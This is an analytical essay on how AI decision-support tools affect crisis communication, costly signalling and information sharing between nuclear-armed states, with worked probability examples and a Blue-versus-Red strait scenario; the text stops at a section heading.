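# Crisis communication, shows of strength and information sharing between great powers when AI shapes their assessments

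## Crisis stability and the place of AI in military assessment

Crisis communication is how governments close to war tell or show each other what they intend and what they would do next. Nuclear-armed states do this mainly through private talks, shows of military strength, and sharing information with their adversaries. Each affects the other government's assessment, meaning its judgement of what its rival is doing, can do and intends. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to form parts of that judgement, so software may analyse a diplomatic message or a naval deployment before any general or president considers it.

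In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, have quarrelled for months over a strait. A Blue frigate strikes an old mine, and the explosion kills thirty-one sailors. Blue does not know the cause. Its intelligence software combines sonar recordings, satellite pictures and intercepted radio traffic, and puts the chance of a deliberate Red attack at 70 percent. Red's leaders know they ordered no attack. But Red's own software detects Blue submarines leaving port and a jump in Blue reconnaissance flights, a pattern that tends to precede air strikes in its training data. It raises its estimate of the chance that Blue will attack within a day from 15 to 55 percent. Blue's admirals want to hit Red's coastal missile batteries before Red can use them. Both leaders have about six hours to decide what to do.

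Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or believes that it must. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) calls much the same idea "strategic stability". When it holds, war can start only if someone chooses it, and two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively, even during a crisis.

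A simplified example with made-up numbers shows what crisis stability depends on. Suppose Red's leaders think they would lose 100 units if Blue struck first, 60 if they struck first and Blue retaliated with whatever it had left, and nothing if they waited and Blue never attacked. If p is their estimate of the chance that Blue attacks, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so Red does better by striking only if p is above 0.6. At 0.55, it would still do better to wait. Real governments don't reason this precisely, but the example shows two ways that striking could become the better choice. The threshold could fall, as it would to 0.3 if Red discovered that a Blue first strike would destroy most of its missiles and raise its loss to 200. Red's estimate could also rise, even if Blue's plans didn't change. The estimate also reinforces itself, because a Red government that looks frightened gives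 Blue a reason to fear Red.

That night could lead to war in different ways. In a deliberate war, a government fights because it sees no other way to protect a core interest; Red might really have torpedoed the frigate to seize the strait. In a pre-emptive war, a government that expects to be attacked very soon strikes first, though it may never have wanted to fight. Inadvertent escalation is a rise in violence that neither side's leaders intended. For example, a Blue destroyer captain hunting for the culprit might sink a Red submarine that happens to carry nuclear missiles, and Red's leaders might conclude that Blue has begun to destroy their deterrent. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies describes a common source of such mistakes. Many sensors, communications networks and missile launchers serve both conventional and nuclear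 forces, so a strike meant to weaken the conventional forces can look like the start of an attack on the nuclear ones.

The distinctions blur in practice, since the other side may take an unintended sinking as evidence of a coming attack and strike first. They still matter, because what communication can achieve depends on the kind of crisis. Reassurance does little to stop a government that wants war, but it could help Blue and Red a great deal.

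### The three tools

Governments can talk privately through a hotline (a permanent direct link between leaders or militaries) or a back channel (a private line outside their public and routine diplomacy). They use these talks to change what the adversary believes about their intentions and about what would end the crisis. Red's leader might tell Blue's president that nobody in Red ordered the attack, and that Red's bombers will stay on the ground if Blue's submarines halt at a certain line. Privacy lets either leader make a concession without public humiliation. But a Red government guilty of the attack would send the same message. Theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false.

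A show of force is a visible military move, such as an alert, a deployment or a test, meant to change what an adversary believes about how much it would lose by attacking and whether the other side would really fight. It can persuade where words do not if it is a costly signal, an act that a bluffing state would find too expensive or risky to copy. Blue may have sent its submarines out of port because it thought Red was considering taking the strait and wanted to warn it against doing so. But Red was not considering this, and its software counted the submarines as preparation for an attack. The same move can deter an aggressor and alarm a frightened government, and the government that makes it often doesn't know which it is facing.

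Information sharing means giving an adversary facts, notifications or data that help it judge events correctly. Because it provides evidence about the event itself, it depends less on the adversary's opinion of the sender. Red could hand over its own seabed recordings of the explosion, or agree to a joint inspection of the hull. But the recordings would reveal how well Red can hear Blue's ships, and Blue would need a way to check that nobody had doctored them. States also arrange some information sharing in peacetime through confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of missile tests, which reduce mistaken fears without limiting weapons.

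### AI that informs and AI that could launch

Much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns machines that might fire them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed this concern in 2024 when they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear use. A Soviet system called Perimeter, which used no machine learning, raised a similar worry earlier. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it was designed to detect a nuclear attack, check for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, pass launch authority to local commanders, using rockets to transmit the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

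AI that informs human decisions is a more pressing concern here. Such decision-support systems sort intelligence, estimate intentions or propose options, while people decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US lieutenant general, argues that there is reason to worry about them. It points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that a far larger number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. An AI tool in one of those ordinary systems can shape what a president believes about an attack, possibly without the president knowing that AI was involved. A rule that only humans may order a launch does not prevent this.

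Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Nine months later Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear networks. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, is more alarmed and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command systems. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as AI in nuclear command, since the term can cover a program that protects a nuclear network from hackers but doesn't affect what a leader believes or orders. Kimball's article is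 also a short editorial that names no specific system, so Scharre and Depp's narrower description seems safer for the United States.

### Where AI enters an assessment

The evidence differs considerably by country. American officials describe their systems at conferences and publish requests for bids. China's programmes are secret, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise some of what they want to buy, and their newspapers and journals discuss how officers should use AI. The largest study of these advertisements, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system. Kimball's statement supports the general claim that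 Russia's military is adopting AI tools. It does not establish whether Russian officers use them to read images, watch for missiles or judge NATO's intentions, so any claim about a particular stage of assessment is inference.

**Sensors and image analysis.** At the first stage, algorithms search pictures, radar returns and sound for ships, aircraft and missile launchers. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, deployed computer-vision models for this work, and the US Navy's Task Force Ocean research effort aimed to beat human operators at tracking tasks. Probasco and colleagues found numerous Chinese requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for technology to analyze flight paths and compare images.

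Better sensors affect the threshold calculated above, because a state that fears for its hidden missiles has more to lose by waiting. Horowitz describes how drones could follow mobile launchers on land and seabed sensors could detect submarines in narrow passages, but doubts that destroying these forces would be easy. An attacker would have to track all of a large country's launchers at the same time, pass their positions to the weapons, and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder targets, because small underwater drones have little power and can barely communicate. However, a government may lose confidence in its forces well before they become vulnerable, and its decisions in a crisis depend on that confidence.

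**Early warning.** Current American systems for detecting missile launches are semi-automated, and human operators interpret their reports, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Contractors are trying to add machine learning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile, to reduce false tracks. The most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon would like next is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The request, which closed on 24 September 2026, describes software that would merge live video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into alerts about missile and space threats. The software should produce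 results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert should include a confidence score and a record of its data sources. Some alerts would go to human analysts, and others could drive automated command systems directly.

If a machine confirms a launch even seconds sooner, Horowitz argues, the leader has more time to think. But there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers must use simulated ones, and a confidence score computed from simulations may mean little in a real crisis. Operators could also rely on the machine too heavily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. DIU's request does not show that American nuclear warning uses such a system today. The idea that China and Russia use machine learning for the same purpose is a guess based on their general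 direction, and Horowitz calls the evidence on how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems nascent at best.

**Fusion of intelligence.** Fusion means combining reports from many sources into one picture, and American use of it is large and well documented. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies, merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). China wants something similar. One of the requests that Probasco and colleagues translated was for a system that automatically correlates intelligence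 from many sources by the target's location. It is not clear from the requests whether Chinese commanders have one in service.

Merging ten systems into one removes a lot of delay and confusion, but it may also remove a check. An analyst who used to see two systems disagree about a ship now sees a single answer, and an error early in the chain can pass through many steps before anyone notices it, which is one of the dangers Shanahan describes. In the frigate case, Blue's 70 percent might come from one misread sonar trace that biased how all the other data were interpreted, even though it looks like agreement among sonar, satellites and radio intercepts.

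**Estimating intent** is the stage that matters most for crisis stability, and the public evidence on it is thin. The best evidence comes from China, where Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools that would use news, social media and business data to forecast political tensions and social unrest. One buyer wanted software that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict "the future direction of such events". Another wanted several large AI models to work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. Probasco and colleagues conclude that Washington must rethink how it sends military signals and manages crises, which is a reasonable inference but goes a little beyond the evidence. If Beijing's picture of American intentions comes partly from a model that processes everything in the open press, then a presidential speech,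 a senator's outburst and a forged video all become inputs, and nobody in Washington knows how much weight each one gets.

On the American side, DIU asks for "predictive threat behaviors" and for software that attributes events to particular actors, but these concern missiles and spacecraft rather than a foreign leader's intentions. Shanahan worries about a less visible route, in which an analyst uses a general-purpose language model for some ordinary task, its output influences a wider assessment, and that assessment feeds into nuclear planning with no mention of the model. In 2025 Shanahan thought language models too brittle and opaque for such work. They have improved a great deal since, but there are still few nuclear crises to learn from, and, as the roundtable's *Introduction* observes, every military has reason to corrupt the data its adversary's systems depend on.

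**Proposed options.** The last stage before a decision is listing what a commander might do. The United States is working on a tool, built from AI agents, that should offer commanders new targets "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). At least one Chinese request was for help planning operations in response to major international events. Kimball fears that leaders under pressure will choose from a machine's list and overlook creative options that are not on it. In the strait, a list built for targeting would include the coastal batteries but might well leave out a telephone call.

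China's official line is that the commander stays in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's newspaper and counted those that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than AI coverage as a whole, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim cautions that keyword counts show what the institution is willing to print, not what officers believe or do. Other Chinese writing gives AI a larger role. In a leading Chinese defence journal, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian argued in 2026 that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to Syzov (2026), in *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*, a report in Ukrainian.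 Xi's instruction that summer was to build an "intelligent military system" step by step, according to state media cited by Varma (2026) in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*.

Who reads an AI system's output matters as much as the software. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Commanders with long experience can recognize when such a system is wrong, but China now has fewer of them at the top, where a crisis would be handled. In January 2026 Beijing announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, by Lim's account the last two men at the top of the Chinese military with substantial operational experience.

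### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 add

The fullest test of these tools so far is the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI there for intelligence analysis and planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure is an official's boast at a conference, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. The bombing of an elementary school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats it as a warning about AI-generated assessments whose underlying intelligence nobody has properly checked. The warning is sound, but the use of AI in the campaign does not by itself establish that software chose the school or that a person working without it would have caught the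 mistake.

Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Ukraine has its own battlefield system, Delta, and that the country's defence AI chief expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions. The four-day fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 is more relevant here because both countries have nuclear weapons. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and adds that India launched "such an attack" in that conflict. The phrase could mean that AI guided the attack or only that the attack struck nuclear-related sites, and it is too little evidence to conclude that AI was involved.

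The firm evidence is about targeting in wars that governments had already decided to fight, and in Iran's case against a state without nuclear weapons. In those wars, speed mostly helps the side that has it. Blue and Red are still deciding whether to fight, so a way to check the 70 percent figure within six hours is worth more to them than an answer in two seconds. Blue's analysts can recheck the sonar data, but only people in Red's capital know for certain that Red gave no order.

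## The theory of private messages and shared information

Red's denial is true, but Blue has little reason to believe it because it is cheap talk. Theorists explain this difficulty by first asking why two governments would ever fight a war that leaves both worse off.

### Why governments fight wars that both would rather avoid

The usual starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can reject a split and go to war. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 beats fighting. More generally, let p be the chance that state A would win, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and its rival B, measured as shares of what is in dispute. Both states prefer any settlement that gives A a share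 between p − a and p + b to war. Because war always costs something, such a range exists whenever the two sides can divide the issue and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

Governments can fail to see the range if they disagree about who would win. When each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Even if each side puts its chances at only 75 percent, each expects $55, which still adds up to more than $100. Fearon doesn't accept this as a full explanation, because each government should realise that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other is hiding. If they pooled their secrets, they would find the deal they were missing, so a full explanation must also cover why they don't.

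Fearon answers that each government has private information about its forces and its willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. A government gets a better deal if its rival overestimates its strength or determination. It may also gain by hiding its strength, because an enemy can prepare for a capability it knows about. In Fearon's model, A can seize some territory, and B must then accept the loss or fight. Suppose B first announces which territory it would fight for. If a tough announcement persuaded A to take less, every B would make one, including a B that would never fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway. The result changes only if B has a reputation to protect or can back its words with a step that is hard on B itself, such as mobilizing troops.

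Fearon finds the same pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because they expected Russia to say so whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for anyone to back down.

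Full information would not prevent every war. Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but at least one side would have reason to break it later. A large advantage from striking first can create this problem, because it gives each side a strong reason to break a promise to wait. Better communication would not remove that advantage, but making missiles less vulnerable to attack might.

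### When cheap talk can inform

Talk looks useless in Fearon's model, but that result depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a speaker can convey when their interests partly overlap. The speaker can't credibly give an exact figure but may be able to name a rough category, and the categories can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

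An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Red's determination to hold its position in the strait is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and Blue wants to match its concessions to the true value. Red would like Blue to act as if the value were 10 points higher than it is. Blue can't trust an exact figure from Red, because Red would inflate it. But Red can credibly say whether the value is below or above 30. If Red says "below", Blue acts on the average of that range, 15, and if Red says "above", Blue acts on 65. If the true value is 20, Red wants Blue to act on 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so Red does best by truthfully saying "below". If the true value is 50, Red wants Blue to act on 60, so it truthfully says "above". But if Red wanted Blue to overestimate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would keep Red honest, and Blue could learn nothing from what it said.

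Listeners can also learn from a tough statement when making it has consequences. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a threatened state can give in, stand firm, look for new allies, build weapons or strike first. A government that makes a tough statement risks provoking the last three responses, so one that cares little about the issue has a reason to stay quiet. A tough statement is therefore evidence that the government cares, even though making it takes no effort. But a government that has decided to fight may also stay quiet, so that its target does not prepare.

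On the night of the explosion, Blue and Red are deciding whether to attack, not bargaining over territory. Each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) uses a standard model of this situation. For a peaceful government, mutual restraint is worth 1, attacking a restrained rival is worth less than 1, mutual conflict is worth 0, and holding back while the rival attacks is the worst outcome. If attacking a restrained rival is worth 0.5 and the worst outcome is worth −2, a peaceful government does better by holding back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other side will too.

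In this kind of crisis a peaceful government has no reason to lie, and what it says can help if few of its rivals are aggressive. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) examines a related game in which each player is either willing to refrain from buying weapons or, with a small probability, determined to buy them whatever happens. Without talk, an arms race is certain under some conditions. The paper shows that if the determined type is rare enough, talk makes possible an outcome in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Talk does not guarantee that outcome, and an alarm during a crisis undermines the condition the outcome depends on, because a government that has just received a warning no longer thinks aggressive rivals are rare. By this logic, reassurance should work better before an alarm than after it.

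Words are even less convincing when the stakes are high. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it a decisive advantage, treats private assurances as cheap talk that would provide little evidence of commitment. Diplomacy is still useful in its account, because governments need channels and working relationships to arrange more convincing steps. In the strait, Red's denial might not change Blue's mind, but the two sides could use the same telephone call to agree where Blue's inspectors will land.

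### Why secrecy can help a leader to back down

Voters or generals will punish a leader who bluffs in public, which makes public threats harder to fake than private ones. But a leader is not always better off making a threat in public, because the government receiving it has a domestic audience too. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, accounts for both audiences and finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

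Suppose Red's leader would lose 10 units by giving way, another 40 from humiliation if the concession were public, and 100 in a war. Blue makes a private threat, and the leader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Blue means it. Standing firm carries an expected loss of 30, so the leader gives way quietly and loses 10. If Blue made the same threat in public and it was no more credible, giving way would mean losing 50, so the leader would stand firm. To get the same result, Blue would have to make the public threat much more believable, and by then it might have left itself no way to retreat. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska Boundary Dispute, an early twentieth-century quarrel over the border between Alaska and Canada. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) adds statistical support from the Berlin crisis, finding that private Soviet statements affected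 White House assessments more than public ones did.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov examine what happens when private messages can leak. In their model, a peaceful government that has had an alarming experience of its rival can make a sacrifice to send a private reassurance. Aggressive governments sometimes copy the message, just often enough to leave the receiver undecided about trusting it. The messages still make two peaceful sides less likely to start fighting, although they do not shorten a conflict that has begun. When there is a small chance of leaks, later governments may all come to expect peace after a successful reconciliation becomes public, or settle into permanent distrust after a failed one does. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer back channels unless the public can be relied on to forgive failures after seeing one success. The governments in the model remember only one past encounter,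 and imperfectly, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a single leak.

### Evidence that reassures and exposes

Economists distinguish cheap talk from verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in a game of verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Red's seabed recordings come close to verifiable disclosure if Blue can authenticate them. This suggests that a government that wants to be believed should send evidence, which raises the question of why governments so rarely do.

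*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers an explanation based on a model of two states, one of which might secretly build weapons while the other watches. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), and it must reveal so little else that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack (the security requirement). Suppose inspectors need enough access to catch 70 percent of violations for the agreement to be worth keeping, but any access that catches more than 60 percent would also show them how to destroy the base they inspect. Then no level of access works, although both sides would gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only violations, the two sides could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation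 to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access in its attempts to overthrow him. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so the absence of direct evidence did little to reassure them. Iraq would have looked much the same from outside whether or not it had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the failure to find an acceptable level of inspection contributed to the 2003 war.

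The obstacle is smaller when a state can check its rival without entering its territory. Between the world wars, the great powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count. France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own military weaknesses. The theory concerns agreements that last for years, so it applies only loosely to a disclosure during a crisis. In a crisis, a government reveals its secrets when the other side is most likely to use them, which should make the problem worse. But it can choose to reveal one recording or one airfield and keep everything else closed.

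### What an alarm should do to a belief

Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much each of these messages is worth. In another hypothetical case, Red's leaders put the chance that Blue is preparing an attack at 5 percent. Their warning tool, which catches 90 percent of real preparations and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless activity, then raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the chance that Blue is preparing an attack is only about 32 percent, even though the tool flags 90 percent of real preparations. If Blue is preparing an attack on 50 of 1,000 nights like this one, the tool flags 45 of them. On the other 950 nights Blue's activity is harmless, but the tool still flags 95. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct. Although the tool is fairly accurate, most of its alarms are false because attacks are rare.

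Using odds is the quickest way to add further messages. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. Each message multiplies the odds by the chance of receiving it if Blue is preparing an attack, divided by the chance of receiving it if Blue is not. For the alarm, this ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 19.

| What Red learns | Odds of an attack | Chance of an attack |
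|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One alarm | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| One alarm, then a plain denial from Blue | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| One alarm, then evidence that is hard to fake | 1.8 to 19 | 9% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| Two alarms with the same errors | 9 to 19 | 32% |

Blue's denial leaves the odds of an attack unchanged, because Blue would send it whether or not it was preparing to attack. Suppose instead that Blue lets Red's military attaché walk along a runway and see that Blue's bombers are unarmed. A harmless Blue could always arrange the visit, while a Blue preparing to attack could stage it only 20 percent of the time. The visit therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.2, which lowers the chance to about 9 percent.

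Coe and Vaynman's argument complicates this result, since a harmless Blue might refuse the visit to protect its secrets. If it agrees only half the time, a visit lowers the estimated chance of an attack to about 16 percent rather than 9, and a refusal raises it to about 43 percent. The fear of exposure therefore hurts an innocent government because accepting a visit is less reassuring and refusing one makes it look guiltier.

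If the two tools make their errors independently, a second alarm is as strong evidence as the first and raises the chance of an attack to 81 percent. But if the second tool gives the same false alarms and misses the same attacks as the first, its alarm was certain to follow and adds no information. In the first invented case, Red did better by striking once it thought an attack was more than 60 percent likely. By that rule, Red should strike after two alarms from tools with independent errors but wait after two from tools with the same errors, even though its leaders would see identical screens in both cases.

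### What AI changes

The best evidence on whether AI systems make independent errors comes from language models, and it suggests that they often don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

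Buying AI tools from several suppliers protects a defence ministry less against shared errors than it might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims and found that in some conditions as much as 37 percent of what two models agreed on was false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but had almost no consistent effect on how often both accepted the same false claim. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict, though this rests on only 17 problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of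 the time, compared with 91 percent for the best single model.

Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula that connects these findings to the alarms. If two tools each wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless activity and their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both flag the same harmless activity is 0.01 + 0.09r. They measured a correlation of about 0.25 between their models' written answers. If the tools' false alarms and missed attacks both have that correlation, the chance of an attack after two alarms is 57 percent. A leader who assumed the errors were independent would calculate 81 percent and might strike.

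These tests used exam questions and written claims, so the figure of 0.25 is weak evidence about real warning systems. Tools that use different sensors may well share fewer errors than two language models given the same sentence. Errors may be more widely shared among tools that draw on one sonar feed, and an adversary who puts false data into that feed could corrupt all their outputs at once. An analyst would need to know where the data behind a second alarm came from before counting that alarm as confirmation.

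**Machine estimates and a diplomat's word.** Horowitz describes a life cycle in how people trust new technology. Early on, overconfidence leads to automation bias. Later, often after the technology has improved, people may trust it too little. Suppose Blue's ambassador is known to be honest enough that a Blue government planning an attack could get the ambassador to deny it only half the time. After one alarm from Red's warning tool, the ambassador's denial should lower Red's estimate of the chance that Blue is planning an attack from 32 to 19 percent. But if Red's leaders wrongly believe that the tool flags only 1 percent of harmless activity, they start from 83 percent, and the same denial brings them down only to 70. They have given the denial its proper weight but the alarm too much, which makes their mistake hard for them to notice.

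**Forgery** makes evidence less valuable. If AI tools let a Blue government that was planning an attack fake convincing proof 80 percent of the time instead of 20, the same proof would lower Red's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 32 to 27 percent. This would hurt an honest Blue even if nobody had forged anything, because Red would have to allow for the possibility. Physical visits should hold their value better than recordings or video.

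Third parties can use forgery too. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, model an extremist who wants two governments to fight. If each government has more reason to be aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, a public message from the extremist can make both more aggressive. The extremist in the model speaks openly, and someone who could fake a president's voice would presumably have more influence. But governments that expected fakes might learn to ignore such messages even when they were real.

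**Time to reply.** Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, expects AI to shorten the already brief time leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz adds that speed makes people rely more on intuitive judgement. A denial takes a minute, while arranging an inspection or authenticating a recording takes hours. Leaders in a hurry would therefore still receive denials and other unsupported claims, which should change their minds least, but would have to decide before the useful evidence arrived.

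**Explaining an estimate.** If Blue told Red that its suspicion rested on one sonar trace, Red could answer with its own recording of the same minute. But if Blue's 70 percent estimate comes from a model whose workings its own analysts can't explain, Red could only repeat that the estimate is wrong. Where Blue can explain the estimate, it again faces the trade-off between transparency and security, because Red would learn from the explanation which sensors Blue has and how to deceive them.

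Zatsepina also points out that software can work as its designers intended and still misread a rival. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity that includes military pressure in peacetime, and Western governments may not read such pressure as deterrence. A model trained on one side's assumptions could classify the other side's routine warning as preparation for war. This is a reason for concern rather than a finding about any existing system, since Zatsepina makes no claim about what software Russia uses.

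### The case that better assessment reduces the need for talk

AI could also improve assessments, although the arguments above assume that it makes them worse or leaves them as uncertain as before. In Fearon's account, private information is one of the two main causes of war, and a government that can see its rival's forces clearly has less need to ask about them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if a state can monitor its rival well enough from outside, the two can reach an agreement without inspections, so neither has to expose its military bases. Zatsepina reports arguments from other scholars that AI could make threat detection more reliable, help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, and help verify arms control, but thinks these benefits depend on a degree of trust and openness that rarely exists between nuclear rivals. Zatsepina therefore concludes that AI is destabilising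 under current conditions. Both this conclusion and most of the optimistic case rest on conceptual argument.

If Red's tool in the warning example caught 99 percent of preparations and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless activity, the number of false alarms over 1,000 nights would fall from 95 to about 10. Blue would need to reassure a frightened Red far less often, which is probably the strongest argument for putting better AI into early warning. But each remaining false alarm would be more dangerous. After an alarm from the better tool, Red would correctly put the chance of an attack at 84 percent. Blue would then find it much harder to reassure Red, because the runway visit that lowered Red's estimate to 9 percent with the old tool would lower it only to 51 percent.

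Better assessment on one side can also widen the disagreement about who would win a war. Before the war of 1904, Japan's intelligence service gave its leaders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Russia's leaders knew much less and thought they would almost certainly win. Fearon argues that Japan could not close this gap by talking, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe what it said about the quality of its forces. Russia refused concessions that it might have made if it had known what Japan knew. An AI system could have the same effect if it gave one government a much clearer view than its rival had.

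Some of what a government needs to know in a crisis depends on decisions its rival has not yet made. Sensors can count Red's bombers and perhaps detect crews loading them, but Red's leaders may not have agreed on whether to launch them, and their decision may depend on where Blue's submarines are at dawn. Blue can learn what Red's leaders would accept only by asking them, and their answer may change with what Blue offers.

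## The theory of demonstrated strength

Blue can also try to deter Red by making an attack not worthwhile, whether or not Red believes Blue's promises. A state can use deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, or deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with more harm than even a successful attack would be worth.

Suppose control of the strait is worth 50 units to Red, a landing has an 80 percent chance of success, and Red would lose 15 units in the fighting. Red expects to gain 25 by attacking. If Blue puts enough anti-ship missiles on its shore to cut the chance of success to 20 percent, Red expects to lose 5. Blue could get the same result without the missiles by threatening retaliation that would do 100 units of damage to Red, if Red saw a 30 percent chance that Blue would carry it out. Denial depends mostly on weapons that Red can count, but punishment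 depends on Red's opinion of Blue's will. Blue's will is harder to demonstrate because retaliating after Red has taken the strait would not win it back and might bring further attacks on Blue.

Nuclear weapons make the difficulty much worse, because Red has little reason to believe that Blue would destroy itself over a strait. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war might still choose a small risk of one. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of moving forces close to the adversary's, where fighting could escalate without an order from either leader.

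Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, and the strait is worth 50 to Red and 80 to Blue. Red should back down once the risk of nuclear war passes 5 percent, while Blue would hold out until 8 percent. If Blue pushes the risk to 6 percent, Red backs down. But neither side knows the other's limit. If each thinks its own is higher, both will keep raising the risk until one backs down or war starts by accident.

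### Signals that cost something

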